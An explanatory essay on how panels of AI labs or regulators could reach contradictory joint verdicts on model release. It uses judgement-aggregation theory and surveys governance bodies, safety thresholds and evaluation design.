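# Consistent joint verdicts on AI risk by several labs or regulators

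## How consistent members can reach a contradictory verdict

Judgement aggregation is the study of rules for combining the judgements of several people or organisations into one set of judgements for the group. It grew out of work on courts with more than one judge, and its results apply to any committee, board or expert panel that votes on linked questions. Its best-known finding is that a group can reach contradictory verdicts by taking an ordinary majority vote on each question, even when every member's views are consistent.

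AI developers or regulators who have to rule together on a model can reach a contradictory verdict even when each of them is consistent. This is an older result, but applying it to a panel of AI companies is new. Theorists have written mostly about judges, workers and legislators. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) mentions AI, but in the context of a system that combines the inputs of several AI agents.

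Suppose that three developers, labs A, B and C, sit on a panel that decides whether a new model may go out. They rule on three propositions:

- p: the model gives substantial help towards a biological weapon;
- q: its safeguards can be bypassed;
- r: release must be withheld.

The labs agreed beforehand that r is true if and only if p and q are both true. This rule allows the release of a model with dangerous capabilities if its safeguards are strong, and of a model with weak safeguards if it has no dangerous capabilities.

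| | p: substantial help | q: safeguards can be bypassed | r if and only if p and q | r: withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Lab B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Lab C | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | **no** |

Each lab's views are consistent. Lab B thinks the model gives substantial help but has safeguards that work, and lab C thinks the safeguards can be bypassed but the model gives little help, so both would release it. Yet the panel concludes, by two votes to one on each question, that the model gives substantial help, that its safeguards can be bypassed, and that it does not need to be withheld.

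The labs' opinions can lead to either decision, depending on how the chair counts them. If the chair takes votes on p and q and applies the agreed rule to the results, the panel withholds the model. If the chair asks each lab only for its final view, the panel releases it.

The propositions p and q are *premises*, which the panel rules on because a further verdict depends on them. The proposition they settle, r, is the *conclusion*, and the agreed statement of how it follows from them is the *connection rule*. The *agenda* is the full set of propositions on which the panel rules, together with their negations. Here it has eight members: p, q, r, the connection rule, and the negation of each. The three labs' rows in the table together form the *profile*. A set of judgements is *consistent* if everything in it can be true at once, and *complete* if, for every proposition on the agenda, it contains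 either the proposition or its negation.

Each lab's row is consistent and complete. The majority row is complete but inconsistent, because p, q and the connection rule together imply r, and the panel has rejected r. Any three of the four majority verdicts are consistent, so the panel must give up at least one, but logic doesn't determine which. The panel could reverse its conclusion and withhold the model. It could also keep its conclusion and revise one of its premises, an option that *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (Pettit, 2001) points out for groups in general.

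### Why the majorities come apart

Labs A and B form the majority for p, and labs A and C form the majority for q. A lab votes to withhold only if it accepts both premises, so only lab A votes for r. According to Pettit, this happens in general when different majorities support the premises and the members who belong to all of those majorities are a minority of the group. It can also happen in larger groups. For example, on a panel of nine, with three members who think like each of the labs, each premise passes by six votes to three, but the conclusion gets only three votes and fails.

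The overlap can even be empty. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, although a majority accepts each condition. The same could happen on the AI panel if it had a third premise, such as that the same help is not already available elsewhere, and each lab rejected a different premise. The labs would then unanimously favour release, while their majority findings on the premises would require them to withhold.

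Whether voting on the premises is the more cautious course depends on the connection rule. Pettit also describes decisions in which any one premise is enough. For example, a panel might have to withhold a model if it gives substantial help towards a biological weapon *or* a crippling cyberattack. Lab A accepts only the first ground, lab B only the second, and lab C neither. Each ground fails by two to one, so a vote on the premises releases the model, though two of the three labs believe that it must be withheld.

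List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* gives figures for how often this would occur when there are two premises and both must hold. In a large group, the two ways of counting disagree in about a quarter of all possible combinations of consistent views. With three members, they disagree in only 6 of 64 combinations. But if each member independently accepts each premise with a probability between 0.5 and about 0.71, the two counts become nearly certain to disagree as the group grows. At 0.6, for example, most members accept any given premise, but only 36 per cent (0.6 × 0.6) accept both. With three labs and the same probability, the two counts would disagree about one time in eight.

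These numbers don't predict how often AI panels will contradict themselves, because labs that read the same test results will not form their views independently, and contradictions become rarer as the labs agree more. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) calls it unclear whether the problem is a significant concern in practice. Still, a panel meets because its members may disagree, and one would expect them to split over a model near a danger threshold.

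### From courts to groups in general

The lab table relabels a legal example from Kornhauser and Sager (1993), *The One and the Many*, a study of how appellate courts decide cases as a group. In the example, three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. The defendant owes them if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it, and the judges split exactly as the labs do. Kornhauser and Sager called the conflict between deciding the case directly and deciding it issue by issue the *doctrinal paradox*. Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, traces the paradox to a 1992 article by Kornhauser alone and adds that the contract case is simplified, since the real cases were too intricate to look paradoxical. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) finds still earlier versions in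 work by Guilbaud (1952) and Vacca (1922).

Pettit saw that the problem has little to do with law and can arise in any group that bases its judgements on reasons, so he renamed it the *discursive dilemma*. One of his examples resembles an AI release decision. Employees vote on whether a danger exceeds a tolerable threshold and on whether a proposed safety measure would bring it back below that threshold. List and Pettit then considered a group that votes on every proposition, including the connection rule, and proved that the problem extends well beyond majority voting.

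Mongin insists that the doctrinal paradox and the discursive dilemma are different problems, although many writers treat the names as synonyms. The doctrinal paradox is a conflict between two *procedures*, and stating it requires sorting the propositions into premises and conclusion. The discursive dilemma is a contradiction within one *set of verdicts*. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, writes out that set for the court; for the labs it is {p, q, r ↔ (p ∧ q), ¬r}, where ↔ means "if and only if", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". All four propositions have the same standing in this set, with no distinction between premises and conclusion.

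If the three labs vote only on r, they avoid the discursive dilemma, because a single verdict of this kind cannot contradict itself. They still face the doctrinal paradox. The model would have stayed in the lab if the chair had put p and q to the vote instead, and anyone who knows the labs' views can point that out.

Mongin also doubts that judges should vote on a legal doctrine, because it may be closer to a command than to a proposition they accept or reject alongside the facts. Members of an AI panel should likewise not vote on a connection rule they inherit from a statute or charter, but if they write the rule themselves, they may well disagree about it, and this can also lead the panel to contradict itself. Dietrich and List give an example with three climate experts. The first accepts that greenhouse gases will pass a certain level, that the Arctic ocean will be ice-free if they do,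 and hence that it will be ice-free. The second agrees about the gas level but denies the link to ice loss, the third accepts the link but denies that the gases will pass that level, and both reject the prediction of an ice-free ocean. Majorities therefore accept both premises but reject the conclusion that follows from them.

### Whether a group owes consistent reasons

The panel can still release or withhold the model when its majority verdicts contradict each other, but other people go on using its findings after the vote. The developer reads that its safeguards can be bypassed and also that it may release the model as it is, so it is unclear whether it should spend six months on the safeguards. Suppose another lab submits a model with the same abilities and safeguards a month later. Its lawyers and its critics can both quote the panel correctly, the lawyers citing the earlier release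 and the critics citing the earlier findings on p and q.

A panel with a written connection rule has a brief to decide only on stated grounds. Pettit argues that such a group should be consistent as a group, because people affected by its decisions must be able to ask for its reasons, test them and hold the group to them later. Pettit calls a group that allows this "conversable". A group is not conversable if its decisions don't depend on its stated reasons, because an objector who refutes a reason has no assurance that the decision will change. Pettit adds that the vote on the conclusion depends partly on how much the majorities for the premises happen to overlap. That overlap is not a reason for or against releasing anything.

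Taking the questions one at a time does not help either. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, then has to decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere, a question its earlier votes already bear on. An AI panel might rule on p when the capability test results arrive, on q after outside testers have attacked the safeguards, and on r a few weeks before launch. Each vote would look sensible at the time, and only someone who compared the minutes would see the contradiction.

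The opposing view is that a group owes only a decision. List calls this the "minimal liberal account" and contrasts it with a "comprehensive deliberative account", on which the group must also decide its reasons jointly and in public. The minimal view draws on what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls incompletely theorised agreements, in which people settle what to do without settling why. List's example is a legislature that votes unanimously to protect a natural habitat. Some members care about science, some about religion and some about tourism, and a majority rejects each proposed reason. Making them agree on a preamble would benefit nobody and could wreck the agreement. Rival AI companies would have their own motives for withholding reasons, because a detailed finding on q could show an attacker which safeguards fail, and evidence on p could expose trade secrets.

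Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, raise a harder objection. They grant that reasons matter more when a group judges facts than when three friends choose a restaurant, but they deny that findings on the smaller facts should always override the finding on the larger one. An expert may be surer that a disaster will not happen than of any single step in the explanation. Suppose lab A puts p and q at 60 per cent each, on independent grounds. It accepts each premise as more likely than not, but it should put their conjunction at only 36 per cent, so by the same standard it should vote for release too. The premises would still pass by two to one, and the panel would withhold a model that all three labs judged acceptable. A yes/no vote also hides the question of whether 36 per cent is an acceptable chance of handing someone a usable route to a biological weapon. At other levels of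 confidence, voting on the premises works better, and Kornhauser and Sager object to any sweeping rule, including one that always favours the direct vote.

Kornhauser and Sager also object that the demand for consistency extends over time. If a group justifies today's decision by its findings on the premises, it cannot drop those findings tomorrow without losing the justification, so each decision must be consistent with everything the group has ever decided. They think this is hopeless for legislatures, where amendments and the order of business determine what comes to a vote. They concede that a court could vote issue by issue, because doctrine fixes in advance what the issues are and how they connect. But they don't want one rule for all court cases, and in 1993 they proposed a "metavote", in which the judges first discuss and vote on which method to use in the case before them. Other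 lawyers find that excessive. Rogers reports in *Issue Voting* that justices of the US Supreme Court have overwhelmingly voted for the outcome of their own reasoning, whatever their colleagues thought of the steps.

An AI panel with a written connection rule resembles a court more than a legislature, so the objection about time has less force against it. The objection from probability keeps its force, but it is an argument against letting the premises govern every case. It does not justify publishing all four majority verdicts and leaving developers to choose among them. The minimal view does allow such a panel to announce only its decision on r. That position is coherent, but much of the burden falls on the developer, because a lab told only "withheld" cannot tell whether to remove the dangerous capability or repair the safeguards.

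## Which bodies rule jointly on AI risk, and how they decide

As of early December 2026, no group of AI developers votes on whether one of its members may release a model, so the panel of labs A, B and C has no exact counterpart. Developers have made joint pledges, agreed to meet about safety standards and begun planning a standards body of their own, but none of these has a public voting rule. European regulators have written procedures for deciding jointly, but the bodies that deal specifically with AI mostly advise the European Commission. The European Data Protection Board, which settles disputes between national privacy regulators, is the one whose votes bind its members.

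| Body or agreement | Members | Questions | Voting rule | Reasons public? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic; others undecided | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | None public | Not announced | Powers not announced |
| White House accord | Six US companies | Each company's own controls; common standards | None public | No known duty | No |
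| Frontier Model Forum | Large AI developers | Research and information-sharing | None public | Publishes technical reports | No |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Any lab that adopts them | Capability reached; safeguards sufficient | None proposed | Undecided | Proposal only |
| EU AI Board | One representative per member state | How to apply the AI Act | In its rules of procedure | Issues written opinions | No |
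| EU scientific panel | Independent experts | Whether a model poses a systemic risk | In a Commission regulation | Reasons go to the AI Office | No |
| Network of AI institutes | Government institutes | How to test models | None public | Publishes joint test results | No |
| European Data Protection Board | National privacy regulators and the EU's own | Disputed points in a case | Two-thirds, then simple majority | Yes | Yes, on the regulators |

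### A standards body run by three labs

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have the plan closest to the imagined panel. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a mostly industry-funded American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had not announced a launch by early December.

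The working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA, with "frontier" meaning the most capable models. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* gives the fullest account of its planned work. SAFA would support outside testing before a model goes into use, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. It would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need an evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models will probably not be in the first round. The founders have not decided who may join, or whether SAFA should run tests itself given that the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this work.

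None of these reports mentions a voting rule, and Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the labs have not set out SAFA's enforcement powers. With only three founders, a simple majority would let any two labs overrule the third, and unanimity would give each of them a veto. The labs might also hand the decisions to outsiders. 李 lists people the working group has discussed as leaders or scientific advisers, including the former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the AI safety researchers Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, though the group had not formally approached everyone on the list. If people like these held the votes, the labs would appear before the panel but not sit on it.

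The labs modelled SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. When FINRA brings a disciplinary case against a firm, a panel of usually three people decides it by majority. The panel's written decision must contain findings of fact, a conclusion on whether the firm broke the rules, and any sanction. The labs have not said whether SAFA will copy this procedure. If it did, a panel judging a lab accused of hiding an incident would rule by majority on linked propositions, like the judges in the contract case, and could face the same discursive dilemma.

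Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on safety testing, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It does not rule on whether a given model is safe, so it has not needed a method for combining its members' verdicts. SAFA is meant to have more power to act than the Forum. According to 李, one person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another such organisation would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new body to respond to public worry about risks.

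### Pledges that each company carries out alone

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which some later reports list as SpaceX. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, the usage that President Trump prefers, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. The accord describes four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

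1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

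Several people therefore judge the same company's controls, but they do so one after another, not by majority vote. If the internal team and the auditor disagree, the board committee presumably decides. The accord allows disagreement between companies, since one firm's auditor may accept safeguards that another firm's auditor would fail.

In the accord's collective commitment, the companies promise to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices. They have published no voting rule for these meetings. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says its terms invite the companies to press ahead and police themselves. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is more favourable and treats it as a step towards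 a standard for self-regulation, with important questions still open.

The accord originally had no deadlines. In October the government's Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told the labs to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December the task force agreed dates with the six companies. Each will form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and will have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The "key areas" that the controls must monitor also still lack a full definition, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. This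 is a more serious gap for anyone who wants comparable verdicts, because the companies could meet every deadline and still audit different things.

Developers also signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development that came from a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft among the signatories. Like the accord, the principles are a joint promise about conduct, and each company judges its own models.

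### OpenAI's proposed limits and the argument over perplexity

A proposal OpenAI made on 30 November 2026 looks more like a connection rule. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to build AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. They want the labs to agree on such limits, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes these two principles and dismisses them as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This dismissal would be unfair if someone independent could reject a developer's demonstration, but neither principle names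 anyone with that power.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already proposed a yardstick for shared limits, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported a week earlier. The yardstick is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. Its *loss* is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens that actually come next:

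loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, the same as in a choice among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a model crosses a limit of this kind when its perplexity falls below the limit.

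Pachocki wants developers to use perplexity to compare their models and to inform common safety standards. He published OpenAI's figures even though they give competitors a clearer view of its position, judging that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this disadvantage (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Mowshowitz thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one measure among several. He also quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who is unsure that perplexity is the right basis for pacing but prefers it to a limit on computing power alone. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a cap on computing power would not address.

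Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He publishes Anthropic's loss figures in return, offers to work on shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool. But he sees drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit, which a complete pacing regime would have to mitigate. Loss describes a model only after the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. It doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers train the model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking three other things: how much AI research AI itself carries out, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab divides up its computing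 power.

Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as something that labs could adopt *individually*. Each lab would promise not to cross a common limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone. A lab must then hold back if its next model would cross the limit and it has not reached the milestone. All labs would share this connection rule, but each would judge the two premises for itself. Because the labs don't vote, no discursive dilemma can arise, but two labs with equally capable models and equally good monitoring could still reach opposite conclusions.

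A common measure would narrow that disagreement, because outsiders could check one premise against a number. The other premise, about understanding and monitoring, would remain a matter of judgement. The number alone would not show how dangerous a model is, since two models with the same loss can differ greatly after reinforcement learning. If the labs later formed a panel to rule on these questions together, they would still have to decide how to count votes.

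### Competitors voting on a rival's product

A panel of labs would also face an antitrust problem that a panel of judges does not. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has a similar ban. A vote by labs A and C to keep lab B's model off the market would be an agreement between two companies to block a competitor's product.

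US courts have dealt with something very similar. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring feared competition from plastic conduit. A private association was about to vote on whether its widely used safety code should allow the plastic version. The steel companies and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The association's rules permitted this, but the Supreme Court refused to shield Allied Tube from antitrust liability. The Court said that private safety standards can help competition when they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure prevents members with a financial interest from biasing the outcome. A good safety motive is not enough to make an agreement lawful, because in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) the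 Court rejected an argument that engineers could refuse to compete on price on the grounds that competition would endanger public safety.

For AI, these cases suggest that a joint body would be safer if labs did not vote on each other's models, or if independent experts made the findings. The body would also have reason to record its findings on the premises, such as capability and safeguards. A bare vote of two labs against a third is hard to tell apart from a boycott, and recorded findings would at least show the grounds for the vote. The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors also treat standard-setting more favourably when it is open to all affected companies, follows a transparent procedure and leaves companies free not to comply. A SAFA with closed membership and compulsory verdicts would fail at least two of these conditions. Aidan Gomez, the head of the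 Canadian AI company Cohere, has already accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reports.

*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that the labs spent weeks describing antitrust law as the biggest obstacle to coordinating on safety. Altman, however, said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). These statements can both be right, because the legal risk depends on the kind of coordination. Sharing test methods carries fairly little risk. An agreement to slow down together carries more, because it restricts what competitors produce, and a vote against a particular rival carries more still.

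Austin reads the accord's approval of regular meetings as a "soft antitrust waiver", but warns that the government could just as easily keep antitrust enforcement as a threat against coordination it dislikes. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, attended the signing and revealed the next morning that the agency was investigating several of the signatories over possible harms to consumers. He is now a vice chair of the task force that deals with the same companies. Austin also doubts that FINRA is a good precedent, because its self-regulation works only under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and SAFA would have no such supervisor. US courts have sometimes exempted financial self-regulation from antitrust claims because a public agency oversees it, and a voluntary accord provides no comparable protection.

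### Advice and alerts among regulators

Public authorities avoid most of this problem because they do not compete with the companies they judge. In the EU, the AI Act gives each member state one representative on the European Artificial Intelligence Board. The EU's data protection supervisor attends as an observer, and the Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, attends without a vote. The representatives need a two-thirds majority to adopt the Board's rules of procedure, and the Act leaves the details of voting to those rules. The Board's opinions and recommendations on applying the Act do not bind the Commission.

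The Act also sets up a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI providers. The panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the Act's conditions for being classified as a systemic risk. A 2025 Commission regulation sets the procedure. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons, though the Act does not require the panel to publish them. The Commission informs the Board and may then investigate. If necessary, it can ask the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

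Under this arrangement, the experts judge the premise, whether there is reason to suspect a risk, and the Commission draws the conclusion, what to do about the model. If the experts issue an alert and the Commission leaves the model on the market, the two decisions can still be consistent, even though they resemble the lab panel's contradictory verdicts, because a reason to suspect a risk is a weaker finding than a ground for withdrawing a model. Only the Commission's decision is binding, and the provider knows whom to ask for the reasons.

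Three bills before the US Congress would likewise give the final decision to a single authority. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and the commerce secretary could stop a release. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would have independent verification organisations do the testing. If several of these organisations examined the same model, the regulator would still have to decide how to combine their findings.

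Government AI institutes have done the most to work from the same evidence. Nine countries and the EU launched a network of these institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In the first joint exercise, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, its tendency to invent information and its command of several languages. They found that small differences in method can affect the results. Later exercises covered AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The network has published no voting rule, and its members use the exercises to improve their tests rather than to pass or fail a model.

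### How the European Data Protection Board settles disputed points

The European Data Protection Board has much clearer rules, set by the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Board brings together the heads of the national privacy regulators and the EU's own data protection supervisor. When a company operates across borders, one national regulator leads the case and sends a draft decision to the others concerned, who have four weeks to object. If the lead regulator rejects an objection, the Board must rule on every point that a relevant and reasoned objection raises, including whether the company broke the law.

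The Board has a month to decide by a two-thirds majority of its members, and may take a second month if the case is complex. If it cannot reach two-thirds in that time, it has two more weeks to decide by simple majority, and the chair breaks a tie. Its decision must give reasons and binds the regulators in the case. The Board publishes it on its website once the company has received the final national decision.

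The GDPR requires the Board to answer each disputed point, but not to vote on each one separately. The prescribed majority applies to the decision. Members can therefore vote on a single text whose findings and outcome are already consistent, which avoids the contradictions that can arise when different majorities decide different points. But a member who accepts the outcome and rejects one of the reasons must then accept or reject the whole text.

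The points in a decision can depend closely on one another, as they did in a December 2022 case about Meta. Meta argued that its contract with Facebook users gave it a legal basis for using their data to target advertising, and the Irish regulator's draft decision largely accepted this. Other regulators objected. The Board ruled that Meta could not rely on the contract and had therefore processed the data unlawfully. It told the Irish regulator to add this infringement and raise the fine. The published decision gives a single line of reasoning for the whole Board, without a vote count for each step, so outsiders cannot tell whether separate majority votes on each step would have supported the same reasoning.

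There appears to be no public record of an AI body taking separate votes on linked premises about a model. The nearest example is an opinion that the European Data Protection Board adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. It covered whether an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, when a developer may rely on a "legitimate interest" in using such data, and whether unlawful training makes later use of the model unlawful. The answers depend on each other. If a developer trains a model unlawfully but then makes it truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, and the unlawful training should not affect that operation. The Board needs only a simple majority to adopt such an opinion. It adopted its answers as one text and left the regulators to apply them to particular models.

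## Fixing the questions before anyone votes

Labs A, B and C can all vote on "the model gives substantial help towards a biological weapon" while answering different questions. Lab A may compare the model with a search engine, lab B with last year's models and lab C with a trained microbiologist, so it is unclear what their majority has found. Before voting, the panel has to word each premise so that all members judge the same thing, write down the connection rule, and decide whether members may vote on that rule. Once it has an agenda, it can check on paper whether majority voting could lead to a contradiction.

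### Three companies, one kind of threat

The labs' safety policies show how far apart the members would start. Most set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three companies' thresholds for cyberattacks. In the table, "uplift" means the extra ability that a model gives an attacker.

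| Company and level | Policy compared | Cyber threshold | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2026 | None | – |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Enough uplift for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Harm, compared with a world without generative AI |
| OpenAI, High | April 2025 | Removes bottlenecks to cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the search for useful flaws and their exploitation | What the model can do |
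| OpenAI, Critical | April 2025 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | What the model can do |

Anterola and colleagues point out that a model can meet OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI looks at what a model can do and Google DeepMind at how much additional harm would follow. A model that automatically finds and exploits flaws in common office software would meet the High threshold. The additional harm depends on how many attackers would use the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. It may be small if criminals already have more working exploits than they can use but too few people to launder the money. Two labs could therefore agree on every fact about this model and still disagree about whether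 it has "dangerous cyber capabilities".

Two releases in April 2026 showed the practical effect. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and started a programme of restricted access. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold that would oblige it to take precautions, though it could still choose to.

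A premise such as "the model crosses its developer's threshold" is no use to a joint panel, because it would mean something different for each developer and could change between meetings. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps the previous version's cyber wording and adds lower "tracked" levels for some other risks. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and one for automated research, but still none for cyberattacks. OpenAI's two levels come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was already rewriting in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has its own risk tiers for cyber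 offence.

### Wording a premise

A premise about uplift needs a baseline. For biological weapons, OpenAI's High threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that other developers measure against human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's. They warn that a moving baseline can hide a rise in total risk, because each model may add only a little risk over the one before. The panel should therefore fix a date or a named set of tools as the baseline for p.

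The premise should also state how the developer will release the model. Anterola and colleagues argue that the same model can be unacceptable with public access and acceptable for internal use. In their illustrative calculation for a model as capable as Mythos Preview, keeping the additional harm below $1 billion a year would require reducing attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what public release gives them. They chose many of the inputs themselves, so the figure is only a rough target for auditors. Still, "the safeguards can be bypassed" is too vague for q, because a safeguard that fails one time in fifty may be adequate for a few hundred vetted customers but wholly inadequate for a public service.

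Members also need to know how sure they must be. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote of its coming model Astra that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*). A lab can accept that statement and still think the model probably lacks those capabilities. If a panel doesn't specify whether members are voting on "has the capability" or "may have the capability", it will count cautious and confident votes together.

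Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons shows how clearer wording can narrow a disagreement. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic conceded in April 2026 that many models already did this if the wording was read literally, though it didn't think those models posed the risk it had in mind. Anthropic revised the threshold on 26 May, according to its published version history (Anthropic, 2026). It now applies if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Labs may still disagree about whether a model can do that, but they would no longer be disagreeing about what "significantly" means.

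Words like "substantial" and "severe" also involve a value judgement. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of an expert discussion convened by the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, describes thresholds as answers to "how safe is safe enough?" The panel can make that judgement in advance, for example by replacing "substantial help" with "at least doubles a novice team's success rate in an agreed trial". Members would then debate whether doubling is the right threshold only once, before they know whose model is under review.

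### A common floor and a shared test

Anterola and colleagues propose that companies adopt a common minimum threshold and a shared procedure for measuring it, though any company could set a stricter one. Their lowest common threshold for cyberattacks uses the 32-step simulation. A model would trigger extra safeguards once its rate of complete attacks was distinguishable from zero. The test would use a fixed set-up, a number of runs chosen beforehand and a budget of 100 million tokens. The budget matters because models get further when they can process more text, and the researchers who ran the simulation saw no sign of this improvement levelling off. No model before 2026 had completed the attack, but both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have crossed the threshold.

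A panel would need to repair one detail of the rule before adopting it. A model crosses the floor only if the lower end of a statistical interval for its success rate (the Clopper–Pearson interval) is above zero. This is meant to stop a single lucky run from deciding the result, but one success always lifts the lower end above zero. With one success in ten runs, the lower end of the 95 per cent interval is about 0.25 per cent. The rule therefore amounts to "at least one complete attack", and the result depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time would cross the floor in about 10 per cent of ten-run tests and 63 per cent of hundred-run tests. Fixing the number of runs, as Anterola and colleagues require, makes companies comparable. If the panel also wants protection against a lucky run, it has to require the lower end to exceed some figure above zero.

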